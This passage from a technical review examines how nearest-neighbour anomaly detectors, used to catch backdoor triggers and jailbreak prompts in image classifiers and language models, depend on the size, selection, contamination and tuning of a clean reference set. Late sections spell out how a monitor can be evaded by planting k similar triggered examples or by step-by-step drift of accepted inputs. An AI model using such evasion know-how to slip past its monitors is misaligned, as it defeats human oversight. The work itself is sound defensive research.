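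The smaller set did not do noticeably worse on the harder anomalies. FPR95 rose from 59.15% to 60.02% for Places and fell slightly for SUN. It rose most for Textures, the easiest of the four collections, from 15.55% to 16.97%.

The best $k$ fell in proportion to the size of the set, which is faster than expected from the density bound. For both the full set and the 1% sample, the best $k$ was close to the number of stored images per class, which is about 1,000 in the full set and about ten in the sample. With a larger $k$, the score would have depended on images from other classes. This match between $k$ and class size isn't a general rule, because Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class.

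These results are less reassuring than they look for a defender with 200 examples. One per cent of ImageNet is still more than 10,000 images, and the random sample included images from all but a few classes. The network had also been trained on the full dataset.

Keenan and colleagues tested much smaller sets of 50 to 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, split equally among the ten classes. The anomalies were images with a single type of trigger, a pattern blended into the picture. With 50 images, or five per class, their detector reached an average AUROC of 0.988 over five random selections. Larger sets usually did better, but the gains were small beyond 250 images.

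Their detector correlates loss traces instead of measuring distances between activations. The version that scored 0.988 averages the five correlations within each class and uses the highest average. A clean image therefore needs to resemble only one class, and the averaging reduces noise.

The figure of 50 also understates how much clean data the method uses. It needs a second clean set to guide the weight changes that produce the traces, and in the main CIFAR-10 tests this set had 2,500 images. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples and a second set of 4,096.

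Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, came closer to testing nearest-neighbour distance with very few examples. They built on an earlier backdoor detector, TED, which works with the order of the neighbours:

1. At each layer, sort all stored clean images by their distance to the input.
2. Go down the list until an image's label matches the network's prediction, and record its position.
3. Apply PCA to the sequences of positions that clean images produce across the layers.
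4. Flag an input if its own sequence has a large PCA residual.

Most clean inputs have a matching image near the top of the list at every layer, but for a stop sign with a trigger, the first speed-limit sign may come much further down in the early layers.

Positions are less informative when the reference set is small. If there are only 20 stored images, one of them is always the nearest, even if it's very far away, and it may have the matching label by chance. TED++ therefore also measures the distance to the nearest stored image with the matching label. If that distance exceeds the spread among nearby clean images of that class, the input gets the worst possible position.

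The table shows the average AUROC over nine backdoor attacks, for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

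On CIFAR-10, TED++ lost less than 0.05 when the reference set shrank from 200 images to 20. TED lost much more, especially when the set shrank from five images per class to two. This suggests that with so few examples, it helps to know how far away the neighbours are as well as which are nearest.

Results for individual attacks were erratic. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.756 with ten images per class to 0.965 with five. Against a blended trigger, it fell from 0.992 with five images per class to 0.368 with two, which is worse than guessing. Results from a small reference set can depend on which images happen to be in it, so one good result with 20 examples is weak evidence that another 20 would work as well.

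More classes also made the task harder. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ averaged only 0.892 over four attacks and TED 0.693, even though five images per class gave a reference set of 1,000 images.

Le and colleagues also removed 40% of the classes from the clean set. If the network predicted a missing class, the detector used the most likely remaining class instead. Average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, removing these classes did more harm than keeping every class with only two images each.

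On TinyImageNet, removing classes appeared to help, raising the score from 0.810 to 0.875. Le and colleagues suggest that fewer classes make the positions less noisy. But the starting score doesn't match the 0.892 from their main test, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

### Experiments with language models

Llorente-Saguer varied the number of safe prompts for his angle-based detector, which he calls LatentBiopsy. If $c$ is the first principal component of the safe prompts' activations, the angle and score for a new activation vector $x$ are

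$$\theta(x)=\arccos\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad s(x)=\left(\frac{\theta(x)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle among the safe prompts, and $s$ ranks prompts in the same order as his score. Because of the squaring, a prompt scores high if its angle is either unusually large or unusually small. This matters because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one of his two model families and smaller angles in the other.

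With about 100 safe prompts, the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from ordinary ones was above 0.90 at nearly all layers. In late layers, 10 to 20 safe prompts were typically enough for an AUROC above 0.85. Adding the prompts in reverse order hardly changed the results once the set had about 30.

The detector can work with so little data because it estimates only one direction and two numbers, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector needs a stored example near every kind of safe prompt. $\sigma_0$ doesn't affect AUROC, because it rescales all scores equally. AUROC can therefore settle before there are enough data to set a reliable alarm threshold.

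The test was also fairly easy. The safe prompts for fitting and testing came from the same collection, so the reference set was unlikely to lack any common kind of test prompt. The angles of the harmful prompts varied far less than those of the safe ones. In one model, their standard deviation was about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for the safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is probably because the harmful prompts share a narrow sentence template. More varied attacks might require more data or go undetected.

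Zhang and colleagues' test of their rank-based jailbreak detector is closer to nearest neighbours. They varied the number of stored prompts on Llama2-7B, always using equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. The table gives the AUROC for three jailbreak methods.

| Benign prompts stored | AutoDAN | DrAttack | GCG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.912 | 0.830 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
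| 1,200 | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.887 | 0.906 |

Increasing the reference set from 200 to 800 prompts helped a lot against DrAttack and GCG but very little against AutoDAN. Beyond 800, average performance fell. One possible reason is that the method, including its choice of ten nearest benign prompts, was developed with 800 prompts and may suit larger sets less well.

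Zhang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the stored prompts matters more than their number. The table alone can't show this, because only the number varies in it. Their conclusion fits another result they report, a mean AUROC of 0.880 for sets with one benign and one malicious source, compared with 0.938 for their usual mixture. However, they don't say whether the two kinds of set were the same size.

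*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses nearest neighbours among language-model activations, with optional PCA. Its score is the share of malicious examples among the neighbours, averaged over a range of layers. The reference set has about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, so a defender can't infer from the detector's good results how well detection would work with a few hundred clean prompts.

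Few studies have tested how the size of a purely clean reference set affects a nearest-neighbour detector that uses projected language-model activations, and none of the experiments described here combines all of these features. LatentBiopsy uses only clean prompts but does not use nearest neighbours, and the detectors of Zhang and colleagues and of Azov and colleagues also need malicious prompts. The best available estimates for a detector with all of these features therefore come from theory and from image classifiers.

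### Why the required number varies so much

In the image experiments with the fewest examples, the classes were known and each contributed the same number of images. Five to ten examples per class were then often enough, or 50 to 100 in total for CIFAR-10. A random sample needs to be larger. If ten classes are equally common, a random sample of 50 will include fewer than five examples of a particular class about 43% of the time.

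Prompts to a general-purpose language model vary in topic, language, length and format, with no given list of classes, and many combinations are rare. A few hundred examples may be enough for a service that only answers questions about train times. For a general assistant, the calculations about rare kinds of input suggest several thousand, though no experiment has confirmed this for a nearest-neighbour detector that uses only clean data.

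The number of clean examples needed also depends on how close the anomalies are to clean inputs. In the rule $n\approx k/\pi$, the share $\pi$ is roughly proportional to $\eta^d$, so anomalies at half the distance require $2^d$ times as many examples. With $d=10$, a detector that needs 100 examples to separate one anomaly from clean inputs would need about 100,000 for an anomaly half as far away. Few defenders can collect that many, so using better activations is usually more realistic.

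Thousands of clean examples are sometimes not enough. Keenan and colleagues gave each of their baseline detectors the same 4,409 clean examples. One backdoor was active only if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.554 for this backdoor, compared with 0.943 for a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase in the same model.

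Projection requires more clean data if the builder fits it to the same few examples that the detector stores. In the worst case, clean activations vary equally and independently in 2,560 directions with a standard deviation of 1. If the builder then fits PCA to 200 examples and keeps all 199 components, the stored vectors are still about 72 apart, but a new clean vector is only about 53 from them, because projection removes the part of it outside those 199 directions.

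A threshold based on distances between the stored vectors would then be much too high, and the detector would accept almost everything. To avoid this, the builder has to set the threshold using additional clean examples that were not used to fit the PCA. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the same effect should produce a smaller error.

With few examples, the components can also be unreliable. Suppose one direction has extra variance and all the others have the same background variance. In long vectors, PCA can detect this direction only if the extra variance is more than about $\sqrt{D/n}$ times the background, where $D$ is the length of the vector and $n$ is the number of examples. For vectors with 2,560 entries, this factor is 7.2 with 50 examples, 3.6 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. Below this threshold, the first component is almost unrelated to the true direction.

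This may help explain why LatentBiopsy needs so few prompts, since it uses only the component with the most variance. Llorente-Saguer also tried a version with two reference directions, which worked best with only the ten highest-variance dimensions. The harmful prompts in his tests evidently differed from safe ones in high-variance directions.

Because the required number depends so much on the data, it makes sense for builders to test their own reference set. They can set aside some clean inputs and measure the distances from these to half of the set and then to all of it, with the same $k$. If the set already covers every kind of input, doubling it should multiply all distances by about $2^{-1/d}$, a 7% reduction for $d=10$. If the median distance falls by 7% but the 95th percentile falls by 30%, the added examples probably cover kinds of input that the first half missed, and the set should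 grow further.

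## Choosing clean examples and keeping bad ones out

Adding examples to a reference set helps only if they are clean and resemble the inputs the detector will receive. These aims often conflict, because hand-checked examples tend to be few and ordinary, while a large sample of real traffic covers more rare inputs but may also contain attacks.

### Where clean examples come from

Researchers usually take clean examples from held-out test data. Keenan and colleagues did so because their method needs images the network hasn't trained on. A nearest-neighbour detector can also use training data, as Sun and colleagues' detector did. This is risky if the network may have a backdoor, because the attacker may have planted the trigger in those data. A test set from the same supplier carries the same risk.

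If a defender suspects that an attack began on a certain date, they can also use inputs logged before then as clean examples. They have to run these inputs through the current network, because activations from an earlier version aren't comparable. It is therefore useful to store the inputs themselves, not just their activation vectors. Old inputs also don't reflect legitimate changes since then, such as a new product that customers now ask about.

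Whether an example is clean depends on the network as well as the example. Zhang and colleagues included benign prompts that look harmful, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, but only if the model didn't refuse them. If a model refuses such a prompt, it is already processing it as harmful, so a detector that relies on activations can't be expected to treat the prompt as benign.

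The reverse problem is harder to notice, because an input can look right and get the right answer while the network relies on a trigger. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can pick clean images from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they missed some. Other attacks leave the label correct and change the image only slightly, and against these, the images people chose were about as likely to be poisoned as a random selection. Checking that the network's answers are correct would not have helped either, since the labels were correct.

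Automated tools for selecting clean examples can do worse than random selection. Under a backdoor attack called Narcissus, a random selection was 90% clean, while one tool selected no clean images at all. The tool reconstructed a typical image of each class from the network itself, then selected the images closest to that reconstruction. The reconstruction probably contained features of the trigger, which is a risk whenever the network used to select examples may be compromised.

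Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a network trained only on clean examples will predict the labels of poisoned ones badly. It works roughly like this:

1. Give each training example a weight that expresses how likely it is to be clean.
2. Train a network mainly on the examples with high weights and measure its loss on the rest.
3. Adjust the weights to make that loss as large as possible.
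4. Repeat this with randomly altered copies of the examples, combine the weights, and keep the examples that look cleanest.

In tests on four data sets with twelve attack settings, Meta-Sift produced completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. It can be selective because many defences need only a clean set smaller than 1% of the training data.

This selectiveness is a drawback for a nearest-neighbour detector because it probably excludes many rare but legitimate examples, which are also hard to predict from the rest. The method also needs the labelled training data, which a defender who receives only a finished network doesn't have.

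### How an unrepresentative set fails

Even a set of correct examples can fail if it doesn't resemble the inputs to be judged. Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard showed how much a difference in length can harm performance. kNNGuard's standard bank for a task contains 100 labelled prompts, none longer than 256 tokens. Half of these prompts are examples of what to reject, so kNNGuard is a classifier rather than a pure anomaly detector.

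One branch of kNNGuard uses the last token's activations from nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer, it standardises the coordinates, divides the vector by its length and finds the $k=13$ nearest stored prompts. These vote on whether to reject the input, with closer neighbours counting more. The final score is an average over the layers, weighted towards those that separate the two stored classes well. The other branch applies the same vote to vectors from a separate sentence encoder.

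Ronchetti tested two models on detecting harmful content and hallucinations, defined as answers that a given passage doesn't support. For prompts of up to 256 tokens, the activation branch had a mean AUROC of 0.742 for harmful content and 0.994 for hallucinations. For prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, these figures fell to 0.554 and 0.556, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On the hallucination task, the average cosine distance to the 13 nearest stored prompts also rose with prompt length, from 0.706 to 0.869 in one model and from 0.676 to 0.842 in the other. A pure anomaly detector with a threshold set on short prompts would therefore probably flag most long ones, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

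Ronchetti tried several remedies that need no training. A mixed bank had the same total size, but half its prompts were short and half had more than 512 tokens. A length-matched system kept two full banks and used the one with long prompts for any input of more than 256 tokens. Ronchetti also added windowed scoring to the length-matched system, scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores. The table gives the activation branch's mean AUROC for medium prompts (257 to 1,000 tokens) and long ones.

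| Reference bank | Harmful, medium | Harmful, long | Hallucination, medium | Hallucination, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts only | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Length-matched | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
| Length-matched, with windows | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

For harmful content, matching lengths and using windows made detection better on long prompts than it had originally been on short ones. These prompts contained signs of harm throughout, so the detector could pick them up in any of several windows.

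None of the remedies solved the problem for hallucinations in long prompts. The best AUROC was 0.607, and its confidence interval overlapped the original bank's. Windowed scoring made detection worse because the answer to be checked comes at the end of the prompt, so the activations at earlier tokens can't contain any information about it.

The results for medium-length hallucination prompts are harder to interpret, because the mixed bank helped a lot while the length-matched one did worse than the original. Ronchetti attributes this to prompts of 257 to 512 tokens falling between the two banks. But the banks also differed in subject matter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from that of length. The short prompts came from one question-answering benchmark and the long ones from two others, and only the mixed bank covered all three.

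However, the mixed bank did worse on short harmful-content prompts, where the AUROC of the two branches combined fell from 0.810 to 0.791 in one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 in the other. Ronchetti attributes this to standardising short and long prompts together, although the mixed bank also had only half as many short examples.

The sentence encoder, by contrast, still reached 0.785 on long harmful prompts with the original short bank. It reads only the first 256 tokens, so it always compared texts of similar length. Cutting every input to the same length is therefore an easy remedy, but an attacker could put the harmful part after the cut.

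For a detector with only clean examples, it seems sensible to keep separate reference sets for short and long inputs, each with its own standardisation and threshold. The same approach could work for any input property that is easy to check and strongly affects activations, such as language.

### Random, balanced and spread-out selection

A builder with more clean candidates than the reference set can hold has to choose among them. Random selection is the simplest method and keeps the natural mix of inputs, so distances still reflect how common each kind is. But it easily misses rare kinds.

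Class-balanced selection takes the same number of examples from every class. If there are ten classes and one makes up 1% of inputs, a random set of 1,000 examples has about ten from that class, while a balanced set of the same size has 100. Balancing keeps rare classes well represented, but it can still miss rare kinds of input within a class, and it requires labels.

Coreset selection tries to cover all the candidates evenly. A well-known example is PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). It looks for a subset $S$ of the candidates $R$ that minimises the largest gap,

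$$\rho=\max_{r\in R}\min_{s\in S}\lVert r-s\rVert ,$$

which is the distance from the worst-covered candidate to its nearest selected example. Finding the best subset is computationally infeasible for large sets, so PatchCore uses a greedy method. It starts with some examples and repeatedly adds the candidate that is farthest from everything selected so far.

At $k=1$, the selection raises an input's score by at most the gap $\rho$, because by the triangle inequality the input's nearest selected example is at most $\rho$ farther away than its nearest candidate. *LUMIN* (2026) notes that random selection gives no such bound but needs no distance calculations.

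Suppose a builder chooses 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and ten of the 1,000 are in a rare language, with activations close together and far from the rest. A random choice has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten. The greedy method includes one almost immediately, because it's the farthest from the others. The other nine are now close to a selected example, so the method may not add any of them. With $k=1$, one stored example is enough for the detector to accept new prompts in that language, but with $k=10$, it would measure them against prompts in other languages and probably flag them, as with the isolated point in the five-point example.

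Greedy selection therefore suits a small $k$. But it weakens the link between distance and density, because it spaces examples similarly in crowded and sparse regions. Its most serious drawback here is that it favours isolated candidates, and a bad example in the pool may be the most isolated of all. The greedy method could pick that example second, whereas a random choice of 100 from 1,000 candidates would include it only 10% of the time.

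PatchCore uses coreset selection mainly to save memory and time. It stores a separate vector for each small region of an image, so the 200 to 300 training images of a typical product yield about 200,000 vectors, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). Keeping 1% of them leaves about 2,000. *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes that the technique has hardly been studied on very small sets of images, perhaps because there is little to reduce. With only a few hundred trusted examples, it makes more sense to keep them all. The greedy method could still help decide which of many unchecked inputs a person should look at next.

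Some methods select typical examples over unusual ones. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took several random crops of each training image and kept the one the classifier was most confident about. It then stored only the crops with the highest confidence in each class. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 30.35% to 26.97% for far-OOD images and from 60.57% to 58.92% for near-OOD ones. But selecting for confidence is risky if the candidates may be poisoned, because networks are often very confident about inputs with a trigger. It also tends to leave out unusual clean inputs.

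### When the source of the reference data changes

Developers often fill a reference set with public data that differ from the prompts their users will send. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of source matters for their rank-based jailbreak detector. They combined three sources of benign prompts with three sources of malicious ones, always using equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts. Across these combinations, the mean AUROC was 0.880, with a standard deviation of 0.034.

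How much the source of benign prompts mattered depended on the source of malicious ones. With malicious prompts from AdvBench, AUROC stayed between 0.879 and 0.894 for all three benign sources. With malicious prompts from SafeRLHF, it was 0.929 when the benign prompts came from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions, but only 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. Testing only one combination could easily mislead a builder about how robust the detector is.

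A detector with only clean examples might be more sensitive to a change of data source. If the change doubles all distances, a rank-based score stays the same, but an ordinary distance score doubles and may cross the alarm threshold.

A quarter of the usual benign set consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. With this set, the detector caught 95% of attacks by one jailbreak method and flagged only 2% of test prompts of this kind. But the stored and test prompts of this kind came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show how the detector would treat similar prompts from elsewhere.

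Adding such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors usually reduced false alarms on those prompts, but often made the detectors miss more attacks. One detector's false alarm rate on these prompts fell from 3% to 1%, while the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%. A nearest-neighbour detector has a similar trade-off, because every clean example stored close to an attack also lowers that attack's score.

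### How many bad examples can hide an anomaly

Contamination of the clean set can ruin some defences. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector of poisoned images that learns from 100 images assumed to be clean. It found 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. Another defence, which tries to remove a backdoor by further training, reduced the attack's success rate to 12.58% with 1,000 clean images. When eight of them were poisoned, the attack succeeded 81.82% of the time.

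These defences train on the clean set, so a few bad examples can affect all their decisions. A method that compares inputs with stored examples should be less fragile. Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set for their loss-trace detector, using a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger. The table gives the AUROC for two of their scores. The mean score averages an input's correlations with all trusted images, while the class-based score averages them within each class and takes the highest result.

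| Contamination of the trusted set | Mean score | Class-based score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Same trigger in 1% of images | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Same trigger in 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger in 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| Different trigger in 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong noise in all images | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Reference images with the same trigger did moderate harm, and those with a different trigger did almost none. The same trigger harmed the class-based score more, perhaps because contamination only has to raise the average of one class to make a triggered input look normal. Poor image quality affected the class-based score even more. Reference images should therefore be free of triggers and similar in quality to the inputs.

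Keenan and colleagues didn't test nearest-neighbour scores in this experiment, which should behave differently. In an average over 2,500 images, 25 bad ones have little weight. But if those 25 are the closest to a new triggered input, all ten images used by a nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$ will be bad.

Suppose a triggered input is 0.1 from each stored example with the same trigger and 1.0 from all clean ones, while clean inputs typically score 0.5. With $k=10$ and $b$ bad examples in the set, where $b$ is at most 10, the average distance is

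$$\frac{0.1\,b+1.0\,(10-b)}{10}=1-0.09\,b .$$

The average distance falls below 0.5 when $b$ reaches 6, so six bad examples are enough to make the anomaly look normal. The distance to the tenth neighbour stays at 1.0 with up to nine bad examples and drops to 0.1 with ten. The k-th distance therefore tolerates more bad examples than the average does, but then fails abruptly.

So the number of similar bad examples matters, rather than their share of the set. If 0.5% of candidates contain the same trigger, a random set of 1,000 has about five of them and only a 3% chance of ten or more. A set of 5,000 has about 25 and is almost certain to have at least ten. A larger set covers more rare inputs but makes a fixed $k$ less safe. Raising $k$ in proportion to the set's size restores the protection but again risks false alarms on rare kinds of input.

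Reference examples with a different trigger should do little harm as long as the two triggers produce different activations. In the last layers of a network, the activations may become similar if both triggers cause the same wrong answer. Reference examples with one trigger could then make inputs with the other look normal. This is probably less of a problem in earlier layers.

Fewer than $k$ bad examples can still do damage if the builder standardises the coordinates. Suppose a neuron averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean inputs and outputs 10 when the trigger is present. With a clean reference set, that output is 100 standard deviations from the mean. Five triggered examples among 1,000 raise the estimated standard deviation to about 0.7, so the same output is only about 14 standard deviations away. The detector may still notice it, but might miss a weaker trigger.

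### Removing isolated examples

The builder can also use nearest-neighbour distances to clean the reference set. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) do this in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* for a score used to decide whether to trust a classifier's prediction. For each class, they calculate every example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour ($k=10$) and remove the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest distances. The score then compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

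They prove that this filter works if a share $\eta$ of the data is scattered noise and $\eta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. With enough data, what remains is close to what the builder would get by removing the least dense

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-\eta}{1-\eta}$$

of the clean data alone. If the builder removes 5% and 2% is noise, $\tilde\alpha$ is about 3%, so the filter costs roughly the rarest 3% of clean data. The accuracy of the result depends on the intrinsic dimension of the clean data rather than the length of the vectors.

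The proof assumes that the noise is spread out, but examples that share a trigger lie close together. In a group of more than ten, the members therefore have short nearest-neighbour distances at $k=10$ and survive the filter. The filter can remove smaller groups, but those couldn't fully hide an anomaly from a k-th distance score with $k=10$ anyway.

It therefore seems better to use a larger $k$ for filtering than for scoring. With $k=50$, the fiftieth neighbour of each example in a tight group of 30 triggered examples lies well outside the group, so their distances are long. In a set of 1,000, removing the 5% with the longest distances could eliminate all 30. However, the filter also tends to remove legitimate kinds of input with fewer than about 50 examples. A person could limit this loss by checking the isolated examples before deleting them.

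Another approach, which Jiang and colleagues mention but didn't test, is to remove examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels. Suppose an attacker adds images of stop signs with stickers on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. In early layers, their neighbours may still be ordinary stop signs, in which case the filter would remove them even if there were many. It wouldn't catch attacks that leave the labels correct.

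Any filter should be applied before greedy coreset selection, which would otherwise favour the examples that the filter is meant to remove. Jiang and colleagues found that their results depended little on $k$ and $\alpha$, and they got reasonable results on larger data sets without filtering. A reference set from a well-controlled source may therefore gain little from filtering.

### Updating the set as inputs change

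Legitimate inputs change over time, so even a good reference set goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues recommend refreshing it periodically as safety norms evolve. Updates probably matter most where the set initially had few examples. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* describes how to correct a PatchCore memory bank with human feedback, without retraining the network. In its experiments, the degree of undersampling in a product's bank predicted whether corrections helped.

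Adding every input that the detector accepts is unsafe, although it is the easiest way to update the set. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, $k$ is 1, and an attacker wants to use an input at a distance of 3 from the nearest stored example. The attacker can first send an input at a distance of 0.5, which the detector accepts and stores, then one that is 0.5 farther away, and so on. After five such steps, the detector accepts the input that the attacker wanted to use. With $k=10$, the attacker needs about ten inputs at each step, or 50 in total, which an automated attack can easily send.

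Adding only accepted inputs also fails to solve the original problem, because the detector flags new kinds of legitimate input, so they would never enter the set. Updates should therefore include flagged inputs that a person has checked. It also makes sense to accept fewer than $k$ examples from any one user or source, because $k$ similar examples can hide an anomaly. The builder can keep an unchanged copy of the original set to see which inputs are accepted only because of later additions.

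Another option is to leave the clean set unchanged and store suspected anomalies separately. Yang and colleagues keep a queue of the most suspicious inputs seen so far. Their score is an input's similarity to its k-th closest clean example minus its similarity to its fifth-closest suspect in the queue. If several similar anomalies arrive, the early ones make the later ones easier to catch. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, adding the queue to nearest-neighbour scoring lowered FPR95 from 30.35% to 21.47% for far-OOD images and from 60.57% to 53.85% for near-OOD images.

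The full method also helped when the type of anomaly changed during the test. When a CIFAR-100 network received textures, scenes and house numbers one after another, in three orders, the average FPR95 was between 36% and 38%, compared with 55% without the method.

This approach prevents attackers from adding their inputs to the clean set, but clean inputs can end up in the queue. This happened when the queue was very large, and detection got worse. It could also happen with a small queue if real anomalies are rare, because the queue always fills with the most unusual inputs available. Those may be legitimate inputs of a new kind, and the detector would then become even more likely to flag others like them.

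## Tuning the settings and the alarm threshold with clean data only

After collecting a clean reference set, the builder must choose a layer, a projection, the number of dimensions, $k$, and the score above which to raise an alarm. These choices all affect which anomalies the detector catches, but the builder has no anomalies to test them on. Clean data are enough to control the false alarm rate, but are much less useful for finding the settings that catch the most anomalies.

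### How published results benefit from test anomalies

Some researchers use anomalies to choose settings. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer for each model using the harmful prompts from his evaluation. He chose layer 20 for five of his six models, and in the sixth its AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's. Fixing layer 20 in advance would therefore have given almost the same results, and even the worst layer had an AUROC above 0.88.

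In their image tests, Keenan and colleagues gave every detector that works at inference time the threshold that maximised its rating. The rating is

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs. If a detector cuts an attack's success from 100% to 10% and costs two points of accuracy, its rating is 0.94. With a threshold so high that 40% of attacks succeed and accuracy doesn't fall, the same detector would get only 0.80. Flagging nothing gives 0.5, so no detector can do worse than that when it gets its best threshold.

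The strongest competing method also used its best threshold, so its average of 0.83 can be fairly compared with the 0.93 of their best online method. But a defender who has to set the threshold without seeing any attacks should expect a rating below 0.93. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a third example in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. Their filter, LADE, compares prompts by the probabilities that a language model gives to 500 possible first tokens of its reply, rather than by activations. They tried seven values for the setting that determines the filter's threshold and chose the one with the highest average accuracy across their benchmarks. That value, 0.90, gave an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.933 for 0.85, 0.919 for 0.95 and 0.777 for 0.99.

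### How much the settings matter

The number of neighbours is often one of the less sensitive settings, as long as it suits the size of the reference set. The number of dimensions can matter more. LADE's accuracy on one model rose from 0.451 with a single token probability to 0.887 with ten and 0.961 with 100, then changed little, at 0.966 with 500 and 0.960 with 1,000. Using too few dimensions therefore hurt accuracy far more than using too many. However, Lee and colleagues kept the tokens whose probabilities differed most between harmful and benign prompts, so this result may not carry over to PCA on clean data.

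Differences between networks can matter more than any detector setting. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. But when they used nearest-neighbour distance to detect pictures of house numbers, the highest and lowest AUROC differed by 0.50.

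The table compares nearest-neighbour distance with the network's confidence in its answer, using results from the supplement by Szyc and colleagues. It gives the share of house-number pictures each method catches at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. The range is the difference between the best and worst results, in percentage points.

| What varied | Nearest neighbours, mean | Nearest neighbours, range | Confidence, mean | Confidence, range |
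|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed for training | 19.3% | 46.7 | 25.5% | 7.5 |
| Split into training and test images | 31.9% | 24.5 | 30.9% | 8.8 |
| Random choice of anomalies | 46.9% | 2.5 | 27.3% | 2.4 |

Choosing different house-number pictures made little difference, so the large ranges in the first two rows come from differences between the networks. Szyc and colleagues suggest that the seed strongly affects the features a network learns but has less effect on how it chooses between classes. That would explain why a score based on activations varies more than one based on the network's output.

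Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, had an even larger effect. Nearest-neighbour distance caught 51% of the house numbers when the network was trained on shifted and rotated images, but only 0.1% when it was trained on images with patches blanked out. The two networks also differed in accuracy (94.8% and 89.3%), but far too little to explain the gap.

These were small image networks trained from scratch, and large pretrained models may vary less. Still, a defender who receives one finished network can't average over seeds.

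### Choosing settings without anomalies

The simplest way to avoid tuning to the test is to fix the settings in advance. Keenan and colleagues used the same settings, including $k=10$ for their offline score, for every image data set, attack and share of poisoned data in their backdoor tests. However, someone has usually chosen the default settings using earlier anomalies.

Another approach is to tune on stand-in anomalies that differ from those in the final test. Sun and colleagues chose $k$ from ten values using Hendrycks and colleagues' 2019 validation method, which uses artificial anomalies such as noise and distorted images. On ImageNet, the chosen $k$ also worked best on the real test anomalies, so stand-ins can work well for choosing $k$.

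Stand-in anomalies can also be misleading. For one of the ResNets that Szyc and colleagues tested, the local outlier factor (LOF) was the best of seven scores at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.838 for the energy score, which is calculated from the network's class scores. For photographs of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100, LOF fell to 0.627 and the energy score rose to 0.878. A builder who used house numbers as stand-ins would have chosen LOF and missed many of the photographs.

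If the clean data have known classes, the builder can leave one class out of the reference set and treat its examples as anomalies, then repeat this for each class and average the results. With prompts, a topic or language could take the place of a class. This test is probably too easy, because the network has learned to tell these classes apart, whereas the network in the earlier example had never learned to distinguish dogs from cats. The test also doesn't imitate a backdoor. It is best for ruling out settings that fail to detect even a left-out class.

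The builder can also check whether the scores are stable by drawing several random halves of the reference set, scoring the same held-out clean inputs against each half, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the scores depend too much on which examples are in the set. But stable scores aren't necessarily useful, since a detector that measured only the length of a prompt would be perfectly stable.

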